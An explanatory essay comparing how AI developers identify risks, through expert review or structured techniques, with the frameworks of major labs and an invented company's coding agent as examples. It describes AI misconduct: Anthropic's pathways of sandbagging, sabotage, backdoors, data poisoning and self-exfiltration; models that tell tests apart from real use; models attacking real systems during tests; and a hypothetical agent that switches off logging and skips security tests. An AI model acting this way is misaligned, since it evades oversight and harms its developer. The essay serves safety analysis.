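# How AI developers identify risks: structured techniques and expert review compared

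## Risk identification, risk registers and coverage

Risk identification is the part of risk management in which an organisation works out what could go wrong. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it as the "process of finding, recognizing and describing risks", and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) has the same wording because India adopted the ISO vocabulary unchanged. Risk identification comes before estimating how likely a risk is or deciding whether to accept it. An AI developer ends this step with a list of risks, which usually goes into a risk register, its record of known risks.

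AI developers increasingly put their approach to risk in writing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, meaning a policy on which severe risks the company tracks and what it does when a threshold is reached. In a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society, cited by Koessler and Schuett (2023) in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, 98% agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should assess risks before deploying a system, and 94% agreed that they should also do so before training one.

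That agreement does not cover how a company should draw up its list of risks. The company can ask people who know the technology what worries them, or take them through a fixed procedure. There is much less agreement about which approach misses fewer risks.

### The stages of risk management

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. It adapts this sequence from ISO 31000 (2018), ISO's general guidelines for risk management.

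Larkfield, an invented AI developer, is about to give its own engineers a coding agent. The agent, built on Larkfield's newest model, reads and changes the company's code and runs commands on its machines with little supervision. In planning, Larkfield decides what the assessment covers (the agent as used by staff, not by outside customers), what it wants to protect, and how much risk is too much. In identification, it lists what could go wrong. In analysis, it tries to work out how likely each item is and how bad it would be, which at an AI company mostly means testing the model. In evaluation, it compares the results with the limits set during planning. This can be confusing because AI researchers use "evaluation" for the tests themselves, which belong to analysis. In mitigation, Larkfield reduces the risk until it falls within the limits.

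ISO calls the last stage "risk treatment", a broader term than "mitigation" that also covers insuring against a risk or knowingly accepting it. Ziosi and colleagues prefer "mitigation" because neither insurance nor acceptance makes harm less likely or less severe. ISO also groups identification, analysis and evaluation as "risk assessment", and Koessler and Schuett follow that usage.

In practice the stages overlap. A team listing failures will naturally discuss how bad they are, and Ziosi and colleagues note that many identification methods also produce material for analysis and mitigation. ISO presents the process as iterative, so a team that finds something unexpected during testing should return to its list. Identification also depends on the scope set before it. If Larkfield's planners leave contractors out of the scope, the identification team will probably not ask what a contractor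 could do with the agent, however good its method. ISO is revising the guidelines, and a ballot on the draft of the next edition, *Risk management* (2026), opened on 7 January 2026.

### Sources, hazards, events, consequences and controls

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. Safety engineers use a narrower definition, the probability and severity of harm to people, which Ziosi and colleagues prioritize for advanced AI. Under either definition, a description of a risk needs several parts, which people often confuse.

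A risk source is an "element which alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk". The definition is broad enough to include things that look harmless. Ziosi and colleagues mention ambiguous decision authority, poor data quality and badly specified objectives. For example, an AI company might not have settled whether the security team or the research team can revoke an agent's access.

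A hazard is a "source of potential harm". Ziosi and colleagues reserve the word for sources with an inherent property, condition or state that can cause harm, such as high voltage or a pathogen. The AI equivalent is a model's ability to find and exploit security vulnerabilities. By this definition, every hazard is a risk source, but some risk sources, such as confusion over who can revoke access, are not hazards.

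ISO defines an event as an "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances". An agent posting a file of passwords to a public website is an event. So is an alarm failing to go off, because ISO also counts expected things that don't happen. An event can also be a source of further risk. For example, the failed alarm gives an intruder more time.

A consequence is the "outcome of an event affecting objectives". For example, if customers' passwords appear online, strangers log in to their accounts. One consequence can lead to others, and the company may then have to take the whole service down.

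ISO defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". One example is a rule that an engineer must approve each command before an AI agent runs it. ISO adds that controls do not always have the intended effect. An engineer who approves two hundred commands a day, for instance, has probably stopped reading them. This problem matters more in AI than in older industries because many AI controls are recent and, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, some have no sustained record of use in real conditions. A team can therefore record a control without knowing much about whether it works.

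### What a register entry contains

The ISO vocabulary does not define "risk register", and companies fill in their registers differently. The table shows one entry that Larkfield might write before releasing the agent to staff.

| Field | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Risk source | The agent works with the login of whichever engineer starts it, and no rule settles whether the infrastructure team or the product team approves its changes to shared systems |
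| Event | To clear an error message, the agent switches off access logging on the servers that hold the company's model weights (the files that make up the trained model). Each team assumes that the other approved the change |
| Consequence | Somebody could copy the weights and leave no trace |
| Existing control | A second engineer must approve changes to shared systems; nobody has checked whether the agent can get round this |
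| Owner | Head of infrastructure |
| Method of identification | Guided workshop with five staff, who asked "what if" at each step of the agent's work; the question here was "what if each team thinks the other has checked?" |

Ziosi and colleagues would add the scope and assumptions behind the entry and its change history. Larkfield's assumptions might be that only staff use the agent and that it has no internet access. If somebody later connects the agent to the internet, anyone who opens the register can see that the entry needs to be reviewed.

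ISO describes a risk owner as a person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage the risk. To name an owner, Larkfield has to clear up part of the confusion that the entry describes. The entry's line on method is what lets Larkfield work out, a year later, whether its workshops find risks that its senior engineers would have missed.

*Risk management* (Standards Malaysia, 2021), an unaltered national edition of IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, lists known weaknesses of risk registers. Registers typically record events, which suits some risks badly. People confuse sources, risks and weak controls, and the tidy format can make them too confident in the contents. Larkfield's entry illustrates the first problem. Unclear authority is a standing condition, and it got into the register only because somebody at the workshop turned it into a scenario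 about logging.

The number of entries also depends on how finely people divide the risks, so a longer register is weak evidence of a more thorough search. Larkfield could split its entry into three, covering logins, approval and logging, without anyone having noticed anything new.

### What happens to a risk that nobody lists

The later stages start from the list. *Risk Management Process*, guidance from the Australian state of New South Wales, has staff identify and assess the existing controls once they have identified a risk. Using the entry above, Larkfield's testers would set the agent a broken task on isolated machines and watch whether it touches the logging, and managers would decide who approves what. Without the entry, nobody would have a reason to run that test or clarify the rule.

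This is why omitting a risk does more damage than most errors in the later stages. If Larkfield's analysts wrongly rate the logging risk as very unlikely, a sceptical colleague can see the rating in the register and dispute it, but the colleague has no entry to dispute if the analysts left the risk out.

Some safeguards, however, work against dangers that nobody foresaw. An agent on an isolated machine can do little damage of any kind, and a person who reads its activity logs may notice an unlisted problem. Standards Malaysia concedes that a risk assessment cannot identify every risk in advance and asks for a mechanism to pick up emerging risks and early warning signs. Listing a risk does not guarantee that testing will find the problem, but a listed risk at least gets a test, which can then be improved. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use,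 so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before deployment.

### Expert review and structured techniques

In expert review, knowledgeable people identify risks by discussion or reading, without a set procedure. At Larkfield, the head of security and two senior researchers might read the launch plan, talk for an hour and write down what concerns them. A structured technique fixes in advance what the team examines, which questions it asks and how it records the answers. Larkfield's facilitator would divide the agent's work into steps (receiving a task, reading the code, writing a change and running it) and ask the group the same questions at every step, even those that seem dull.

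Experts take part in both structured techniques and expert review, so the comparison is between ways of using what experts know. The same three people could do either, and a structured technique would produce little of value if the people using it knew nothing about coding agents.

Most real meetings fall between these two. Standards Malaysia notes that people use "brainstorming" loosely for almost any group discussion, and it separates an unstructured form from a structured one. In the unstructured form, the facilitator starts a train of thought and keeps it moving. In the structured form, the facilitator breaks the issue into sections and has prepared prompts for when ideas run out. Interviews vary in the same way, from a fixed set of questions to an open conversation. A Larkfield meeting with an agenda of four topics and no prompts would be partly structured. So when somebody reports that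 a structured method beat an unstructured one, it helps to know how much structure each had.

Standards Malaysia states that a structured technique "is likely to be more comprehensive than an unstructured or semi-structured workshop", but cites no study for this at that point in the text. It also says that a structured technique makes it easier to demonstrate due diligence, which could be true even if the first claim were false. A regulator or a court may well want evidence that Larkfield looked for risks systematically, and a completed worksheet provides it even if an hour's conversation would have found the same risks.

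Koessler and Schuett advise AI developers to use several techniques in any given situation to get a fuller picture of the risks.

### Coverage and its substitutes

Coverage is the share of the risks that exist which an assessment has listed. It is the quantity at issue when people argue about which method misses less:

coverage = (existing risks on the list) ÷ (all existing risks)

Suppose Larkfield's register holds 40 genuine risks. Its coverage is 80% if 50 risks exist and 10% if 400 exist, but the register looks the same either way. Nobody has a full list of the risks that exist, so coverage can't be calculated. ISO's vocabulary notes that residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment, can include unidentified risk. When a company reports that its residual risk is acceptable, it can only mean the risks it knows about.

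Researchers who want to compare methods therefore need a substitute they can count. They have three main options, each flawed in a different way.

One way to estimate coverage is to compare the risks found by independent teams. Two Larkfield teams assess the same agent separately, and each lists 40 risks. If 35 appear on both lists, there is probably not much left to find. If only five do, each team has missed most of what the other found, and both have presumably missed many other risks. A statistical method called capture-recapture uses the overlap to estimate how many. The method assumes that the teams are independent, but two teams of software engineers with the same training tend to notice and overlook the same things, so their lists agree and coverage looks better than it is. The estimate also depends on whether "agent disables logging" and "agent weakens monitoring" are counted as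 one risk or two.

Another substitute is to compare the register with later incidents. Larkfield waits a year, then checks how many of the year's incidents were in its register. These risks were certainly real, but a year of incidents contains few rare disasters, which are the risks that AI developers worry about most. The comparison can also make a good register look worse than it is, because if Larkfield lists a risk and then fixes it, no incident follows, and the incidents that do occur come disproportionately from the risks it missed. Incidents at other companies add data, and some are collected in public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Ziosi and colleagues caution that many such databases depend on voluntary reports, which may favour incidents that attracted public attention over those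 that were most probable or most severe. Past incidents are also a poor guide to kinds of failure that have yet to happen.

The remaining substitute is to give the finished list to outside reviewers and count the risks they add. Standards Malaysia suggests something similar when it recommends red teaming, which here means looking at a problem as an adversary or competitor would to check that the team has overlooked nothing relevant. AI developers often use the same term for attempts to provoke harmful output from a model. The count gives an upper limit on coverage. If reviewers add ten genuine, separate risks to Larkfield's 40, coverage was at most 80%, and it may have been far lower because the reviewers will have missed risks too. If they add nothing, the list may be complete, but the reviewers may instead have been in a hurry, or reading Larkfield's 40 entries first may have fixed their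 attention on the same parts of the system.

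## Expert review: how AI developers find risks today

AI developers find risks mostly by expert review. A company names a few categories of severe harm in its safety framework, staff and invited specialists work out how a model could contribute to each, and senior people read the result. Most published frameworks contain little on how the company would discover a risk outside those categories. This is probably due in part to immaturity, but there is also a serious argument that fixed procedures suit AI badly and that knowledgeable people should be free to choose what they investigate.

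### How safety frameworks choose their risks

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, had four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. The April 2025 version sets five conditions for tracking a type of capability: OpenAI can describe a plausible route from the capability to harm, it can measure the capability, the harm would be severe, existing tools could not already cause it, and it would be immediate or beyond repair. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Three categories met the conditions: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

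These conditions sort risks that people have already thought of, but they don't help anyone think of new ones. The condition about measurement also makes newly noticed risks harder to include, because nobody has built a test for them yet. Suppose a researcher at Larkfield suspects that engineers stop reading the agent's code once it has been right for a month. Under rules like these, her suspicion could not become a tracked risk until somebody worked out how to measure it.

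OpenAI consults specialists inside and outside the company. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that OpenAI had admitted its safety framework was outdated and was rewriting it.

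Other developers start from similar categories. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds for misuse, such as cyberattacks, and for automated AI research. It added harmful manipulation in September 2025. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta worked backwards from catastrophic outcomes to the steps that could lead to them. This is closer to a structured method, but people at Meta still chose the outcomes.

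Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, criticize current methods for often relying on selective testing and on undocumented assumptions about which risks to prioritize. The undocumented assumptions matter more for identification. OpenAI's framework gives the conditions but not the list of candidate risks that OpenAI checked against them, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI rejected a missing risk or never thought of it.

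### Looking for risks outside the categories

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It published a score and its reasons for each company on each criterion, 780 scores in all. The criteria on risk identification cover how a company classifies known risks, searches for unknown ones, and models the steps from a risk to a harm.

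The median company scored 16% on risk identification. A hypothetical company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 47%, but no company combines all of those practices. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks because their frameworks focus on predefined categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and have no process for detecting others.

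Stelling and colleagues scored companies on their written commitments, and they acknowledge that the median of 16% may not reflect what companies actually do. They also acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. A company could have excellent people looking for unfamiliar risks all year and score zero because its framework doesn't mention this work. The scoring criteria come from a risk management framework that SaferAI's own researchers adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so anyone who thinks those industries are a poor model for AI will give a low score little weight. The scores do show that outsiders can't rely on most companies to search for such risks, because most haven't promised to.

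Some expert review includes open-ended exploration. According to its published documentation for GPT-4o, a model released in 2024 that could hold spoken conversations, OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers and asked them to discover capabilities and assess novel risks as well as attack the model's safeguards. On rare occasions during testing, the model began to imitate the user's voice unprompted. A checklist written for text models would not have covered this. OpenAI then built a classifier to detect any voice outside its approved set. The documentation says only that the imitation occurred during testing, so either open-ended exploration or a routine check may have revealed it.

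More recently, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed the sources its risk assessments draw on: model evaluations, outside research and data, literature reviews, market analyses, internal and external experts, experience with other deployed models, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. A team that used all of these would probably find more risks than one that used two. But the list only covers where to look, so two teams could ask quite different questions of the same sources. That freedom distinguishes expert review from a structured technique.

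Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list scenarios for deliberate misuse. They add that general-purpose models make this harder, because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources. Providers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter came out in July 2025. Signatories must treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also list other risks that could stem from the model, starting from broad categories such as public health, public security and fundamental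 rights. They must consider information about the model and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, and then decide which of the listed risks are systemic.

The Code also requires signatories to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify and to include open-ended testing in their evaluations to find unexpected behaviour. It calls risk identification a structured process, meaning that it fixes the headings and the order of work. The company still chooses who takes part, which questions they ask and when they stop, so a signatory could satisfy much of the process with a well-documented meeting of experts.

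California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53) is mostly about disclosure. According to Stelling and colleagues' summary, large developers must publish a framework that describes their approach to risk, including risks from models they use only internally, and face fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. It remains unclear what counts as a violation. Companies can reduce their exposure to fines by promising less, so cautious lawyers have a reason to leave a broad commitment to search for unknown risks out of the framework.

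### Risks that developers know about and leave out

The law has already changed which risks developers list. Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and innovation, compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. His paper, *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), opens with OpenAI's persuasion category. OpenAI gave persuasion its own scale from low to critical in December 2023. It removed the category in April 2025 because persuasion did not fit a framework for severe harms of the specified size, and said it would deal with such risks through usage policies and investigations of misuse. In May 2026 OpenAI brought back much of the category under the name "harmful manipulation", in a document that OpenAI (2026) said sets out how its practices align with California's act and the EU Code.

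Maynard sees little evidence that the danger from persuasion had suddenly risen in between. Regulators had started to influence the list. He proposes four filters that decide which risks stay in a company's own framework: whether the company can measure the risk, whether the harm is severe enough, whether the risk can be audited, and how much managing it would hurt the company's ability to compete. He calls the gap between the risks a company chooses to list and those regulators choose for it the "safety differential".

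The paper is a preprint that began as an experiment. Maynard drafted an earlier version with Claude Fable 5, a model made by one of the companies he was studying, then rewrote it himself. But the history of the persuasion category comes from dated public documents, so it doesn't depend much on his interpretation.

No identification method would have changed OpenAI's decision on persuasion. OpenAI had identified the risk, described it and built a scale for it, and then decided that it belonged elsewhere. A structured technique might have put persuasion on a longer internal list, but the same conditions would have excluded it again. So when critics count the risks missing from a framework, they combine risks that a better search could have found with risks that the developer found and chose to leave out.

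The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also lack a tracked category for competitive dynamics, the pressure to cut corners in a race with other developers. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts ranked this among the three types of AI risk they expected to cause the most severe harm between 2025 and 2030 if organisations carried on as they are. The other two were dangerous capabilities and weaponisation, which all three frameworks address. Staff at these companies have very likely thought of competitive dynamics, even though their frameworks don't track it.

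### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the fullest public account of how a developer reasons about its own list of risks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, commits it to periodic risk reports and has sections on their scope, contents, procedures and external review. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July.

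Anthropic organises its August 2026 risk report around threat models, which describe who or what could cause a harm and by which steps. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post that goes through the report's main argument, lists three: misalignment in high-stakes settings (an AI model with a lot of access acting against its developer's intentions), risks from automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post on rud.is, lists four, with non-novel chemical and biological weapons as a separate category. As with register entries, the count depends on how people divide the risks.

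Under misalignment, Anthropic lists eight pathways, which the post groups into pairs:

| What the model would do | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Interfere with safety research | Hold back effort across many tasks ("sandbagging"); sabotage particular projects |
| Help future misaligned models | Hide backdoors in code; poison the data used to train later models |
| Escape control | Copy itself out and run on outside computers; keep running unnoticed inside Anthropic |
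| Act within other organisations | Undermine research at other AI developers; undermine decisions in major governments |

Anthropic then divides the expected catastrophic harm from its most capable models into three parts:

total harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through any other pathway + harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose

The part on the eight pathways gets by far the most attention. Anthropic splits it by type of misalignment (already observed, unknown but pervasive, and unknown but appearing only in certain contexts). It treats the risk from each type as roughly the product of how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the company is to fail to stop it. For example, Anthropic rates the likelihood of already observed misalignment as high, but rates both the harm and the chance of failing to stop it as low. Readers can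 dispute each factor separately, which is an advantage over a committee's overall verdict.

A single claim, Claim 7, covers harm through any other pathway. The post phrases it as "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic's experts have not missed anything important.

### Testing the claim that "threat modeling is sufficient"

According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic argues that its staff thought carefully about how misalignment could play out, that the eight pathways cover the possibilities they could think of, and that there is a strong case that each pathway is unlikely or that Anthropic would detect or mitigate it in time. The post describes this argument as unsatisfying and as amounting to "we tried our best". The argument supports the conclusion that other pathways carry little risk only if the pathways staff failed to think of are improbable or minor, or if the safeguards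 against the eight also work against them.

Anthropic's staff plausibly searched carefully, and the record gives this some support. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed a pilot version of the report in 2025, when Anthropic listed nine pathways. The 2026 list keeps eight of them, dropping leaks that sabotage the developer, and the pathways have otherwise barely changed. Perhaps the first search found nearly everything, but the list could be just as stable if staff started each year from the previous year's version. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) did include a section headed "Other pathways", so the company does treat the question of whether its list is complete as open.

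Outside review is one way to check whether staff have missed any risks. Anthropic set up internal and external review for the pilot partly to find such gaps. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 report, the reviewers saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. They concluded that Anthropic's experts, despite knowing the field well, had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI fully automates it. The example is only indirect evidence about Claim 7, because it concerns automated research rather than the eight misalignment pathways.

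The eight pathways cover only misaligned behaviour by a model. When Anthropic set out this threat model in an April 2026 document, it excluded honest mistakes and intentional misuse by people. Larkfield's logging risk would fall outside the threat model because its agent has no hostile aim, so Claim 7 would not cover that risk even if the claim were entirely true. Anthropic is entitled to limit a threat model, but a reader might take "sufficient" to mean that the company has considered all the ways its models could cause a catastrophe, which the argument does not show.

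Is whatever the experts did not think of at least improbable? That depends on how good their search was. Call *p* the probability, before anyone looks, that an important ninth pathway exists, and *d* the probability that the search would have found it if it did. If the search finds nothing, the probability that a ninth pathway exists falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

Suppose the probability that such a pathway exists is 50% before the search (*p* = 0.5). If the search finds nine in ten such pathways, an empty result lowers that probability to about 9%. If it finds only three in ten, an empty result lowers it to about 41%. The strength of "we looked hard and found nothing more" as evidence therefore depends on *d*, the share of such pathways the search finds. Nobody has measured *d* for Anthropic's method or anyone else's in AI, and Claim 7 gives no estimate.

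The best defence of Claim 7 is that harm through an unlisted pathway still requires a misaligned model, and most of the report gives reasons to think that Anthropic's models have no severe hidden misalignment. If these reasons are good, harm through a ninth pathway is nearly as unlikely as harm through the other eight. Monitoring may also catch sabotage through an unlisted pathway.

This defence relies more heavily on Claim 1 of the report, that models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. The LessWrong post calls this the most important claim, because Anthropic repeatedly treats the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that there is none. That inference is sound only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment, and there are some reasons to doubt that it would. In 2026, Claude models attacked real systems during tests. According to Rep. Casar's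 office, in a letter from Congress about these incidents, the earliest went undetected for roughly three months, and Anthropic began to review its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

The weapons part of the report contains a plainer example. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web) describes how conversations by Anthropic's contractors ran for eleven months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself and retroactively worsened its February rating. The register had listed biological weapons and a control for them all along, but nobody had noticed that the control did not cover these conversations. Somebody had to ask whether the filter was on for each group of users, because reading the register would not have revealed the gap.

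Confidence in the ratings has also fallen because some evaluations no longer detect gains in capability. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), quotes the report's statement that this is true of Anthropic's most concrete task-based evaluations, and that the company is therefore less confident than before in its assessment of its strongest internal model. When tests can no longer distinguish one model from the next, developers rely more on people's judgement to spot new dangers.

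Claim 7 therefore seems to me better supported as a statement about effort than as a statement about risk.

 The published evidence shows that capable people searched, and leaves open how much such a search usually finds.

### OpenAI's safety reviews

OpenAI's most recent account of its process, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), is instead organised by the stages of a model's life. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. When staff start to use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. When customers get access, OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale. A safety review involving the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee comes before each move to the next stage.

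OpenAI's plan depends less than Anthropic's on a complete list of dangers, because isolation and monitoring also guard against some that nobody foresaw. Anthropic has such safeguards too, but the two companies present their reasoning differently. OpenAI's reviewers still have to decide what to test for and what the monitors should flag, based on somebody's idea of what could go wrong. Anthropic sets out that idea pathway by pathway, so outsiders can criticize it. OpenAI tells outsiders when a review takes place and who sits on it, but much less about which possibilities the reviewers considered.

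OpenAI has signed safety agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four will get access to things like unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. One stated purpose is to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Transluce, for instance, will examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations to see what is missing. This is still expert review, but the experts are more independent, and it may well be the most valuable change a developer can make without adopting a new technique. Its success will depend partly on whether the evaluators draw up their own ideas before they read OpenAI's.

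### The case for expert review

People who favour expert review have four main arguments, and they are better than the framework scores might suggest.

People who work with a new system often know things about it that nobody has written down. An engineer at Larkfield who has watched the agent for three months may know that it gets reckless after several failed attempts at a task, though she might struggle to say how she knows. If asked what worries her, she will probably mention it early. A facilitator with prepared questions may miss it if none of them touches on it, and whoever wrote the questions had not watched the agent.

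Speed also matters, because a procedure that takes a team several weeks may describe a system that has since been replaced. Anthropic's August report, for example, covered its models as of 15 July, and the company had released another model, Claude Opus 5, by the time the report appeared. Three experts can meet the day after a training run and again the following week. A quick search repeated for every version could find more risks over a year than a single thorough one, although nobody appears to have tested this with AI developers.

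Free discussion lets people pursue unexpected findings. If GPT-4o starts to speak in the user's voice, it makes sense to drop the agenda and spend the afternoon finding out what triggers it, whether the model can imitate a third person, and whether the imitation could fool a bank. A team working through a worksheet might record the oddity and go on to the next step. Structured techniques allow detours, but a team with forty steps left is less likely to take one.

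The last argument is that the older methods assume a machine unlike AI, such as a pump, which has a known set of parts that can each fail in a few ways. Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025), in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, point out that most engineering projects have bounded results, and that builders can estimate the bounds reasonably well. A bridge collapse, for example, won't kill a billion people. Such estimates often fail for frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues add that most standards for AI risk management date from when systems were narrow and built for one purpose. OpenAI makes a similar point in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) about safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. According to OpenAI, they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because of the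 complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

This is the strongest of the four arguments, and the easiest to stretch too far. OpenAI regards safety cases as a goal and wants structured documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, so it does not oppose structure. Collman and colleagues conclude that developers are too confident, and this applies equally to developers whose confidence comes from a meeting. If nobody can list the parts of a system, a technique that starts from such a list will miss things, but experts reviewing the system cannot list its parts either. The argument shows that some techniques will transfer badly. Showing that expert review does better also requires a reason to trust the experts' sense of where to look.

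### When expert intuition is reliable

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied people such as fireground commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds without comparing options. In their 2009 article *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that intuition is mostly recognising a cue and recalling what it meant in earlier cases. It deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the person has had a long opportunity to learn those regularities, with feedback. Firefighters and experienced nurses can meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters generally don't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure where neither condition holds.

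For everyday failures of AI systems, the conditions hold fairly well. Larkfield's engineer sees the agent attempt hundreds of tasks and learns within minutes whether each attempt worked. A tester who tries every day to get around a model's safeguards sees the result of each attempt almost at once. When people like these say something about a new model feels wrong, a company should listen, even if they can't explain why. New versions weaken this point somewhat, because habits learned from one model may not carry over to the next, though some surely do.

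Rare and severe harms don't meet the conditions for developing reliable expert judgement. Nobody has seen a model poison its successor's training data and cause a catastrophe, so nobody has learned which early signs precede one. Failures that do occur can go unnoticed for months, while the people who judged the system safe make many similar judgements without correction. Kahneman and Klein observed that professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others, and don't always know which are which. An AI researcher who is excellent at predicting how a model will behave on a coding task may be no better than an informed outsider at imagining how it could undermine a government.

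Their article concerned judgements about a situation in front of the expert. Drawing up a list of risks is worse in one way, because developers test only the listed risks. An expert who leaves a risk off the list finds out only if the harm occurs and somebody traces it back to the omission. Experts therefore get very little practice at noticing their own gaps, however long they have worked on AI.

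## Structured techniques: how they work and the case for them

Experts who draw up a list of risks seldom learn what they left off it. Structured techniques are meant to solve this by making experts answer questions they did not choose and by recording the answers, including blank ones. The techniques differ mainly in their starting point, which can be a past accident, somebody else's list, a step in the work or a harm the team wants to prevent.

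### Case studies

In a case study, a team works out what caused a past accident or near miss and asks whether the same causes exist in its own organisation. The incident can come from the team's own company, a competitor or another industry.

Larkfield could start with the Anthropic contractors whose conversations ran for eleven months without filters against biological weapons. The team notes that Anthropic had a control that did not cover one group of users, and that nobody noticed. It then restates the cause in general terms, for example "people believed that a control covered everyone, but it had an exception", and looks for such exceptions at Larkfield. The company's main control is the rule that a second engineer approves changes to shared systems, so the team asks whether the agent ever runs in a way that avoids the rule. It finds that a timer starts the agent every night to update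 old software packages. Because no engineer starts these runs, the approval request goes to a mailbox that nobody reads, and after an hour the system lets the change through.

Restating the cause takes the most judgement. If the team writes "missing biology filters", it learns nothing, because Larkfield has no such filters. If it writes "a control failed", the description fits every company and doesn't help the team decide what to check. Koessler and Schuett left root cause analysis, a common name for this kind of inquiry, off their list of recommended techniques because a team needs another technique, such as "what if" questions, to carry it out.

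Incident databases are also skewed towards publicised events, so Larkfield would probably read a lot about chatbots that embarrassed their owners and little about agents that quietly damaged a company's internal systems. Records of ordinary faults help a bit. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) reports a manual analysis of 385 faults, drawn from 13,602 closed issue reports and accepted code changes in 40 widely used software projects for AI agents, and sorts them by type, symptom and root cause. Few of these faults would make the news, but the collection contains only faults that somebody noticed, so a failure with no visible symptom would still be missing.

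### Comparative analysis

In a comparative analysis, a team checks its register against lists made by others. For each item, the team records whether the register covers it, whether it is irrelevant (and why), or whether there is a gap. The lists can be other developers' safety frameworks, the four systemic risks in the EU Code of Practice, standards, or public collections. Ziosi and colleagues mention several of these collections, including the AI Risk Repository and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics that attackers use against AI systems.

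Larkfield's team might also use the 385 faults as a checklist. The researchers mapped the faults to parts of an agent, such as its use of tools, the environment it runs in, and its context and memory. Larkfield's register has entries about tools and environments but none about memory, so the team asks what the agent remembers and finds that it keeps notes between tasks. In one project it wrote "skip the slow tests, they always pass", and it has since followed this note in another project, where the slow tests check security.

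The lists a team compares itself with largely determine which gaps it can find. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many developers' frameworks focus more on what models can do and tend to do than on how people deploy them and what they connect them to. If Larkfield compared itself only with other developers, it would find few gaps in its coverage of deployment, because the others have the same gaps. A list from another industry could help more. Koessler and Schuett describe an aviation scheme that divides the causes of human error into unsafe actions by individuals and latent conditions in the system. Larkfield's register mentions engineers who approve changes without reading them, which is an unsafe action. The scheme would prompt the team to look for a latent condition behind it, such as a rota that leaves one person to approve everything at weekends.

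A team can also use a classification to think of risks that nobody has listed. Koessler and Schuett distinguish taxonomies, which are based on data, from typologies, which are based on abstract concepts. They suggest typologies for catastrophic AI risks, because no such catastrophe has happened, and taxonomies for the sources of those risks, for which some data exist. Either way, the team collects the risks it already knows, arranges them in categories that do not overlap and together cover everything, and tries to fill the gaps.

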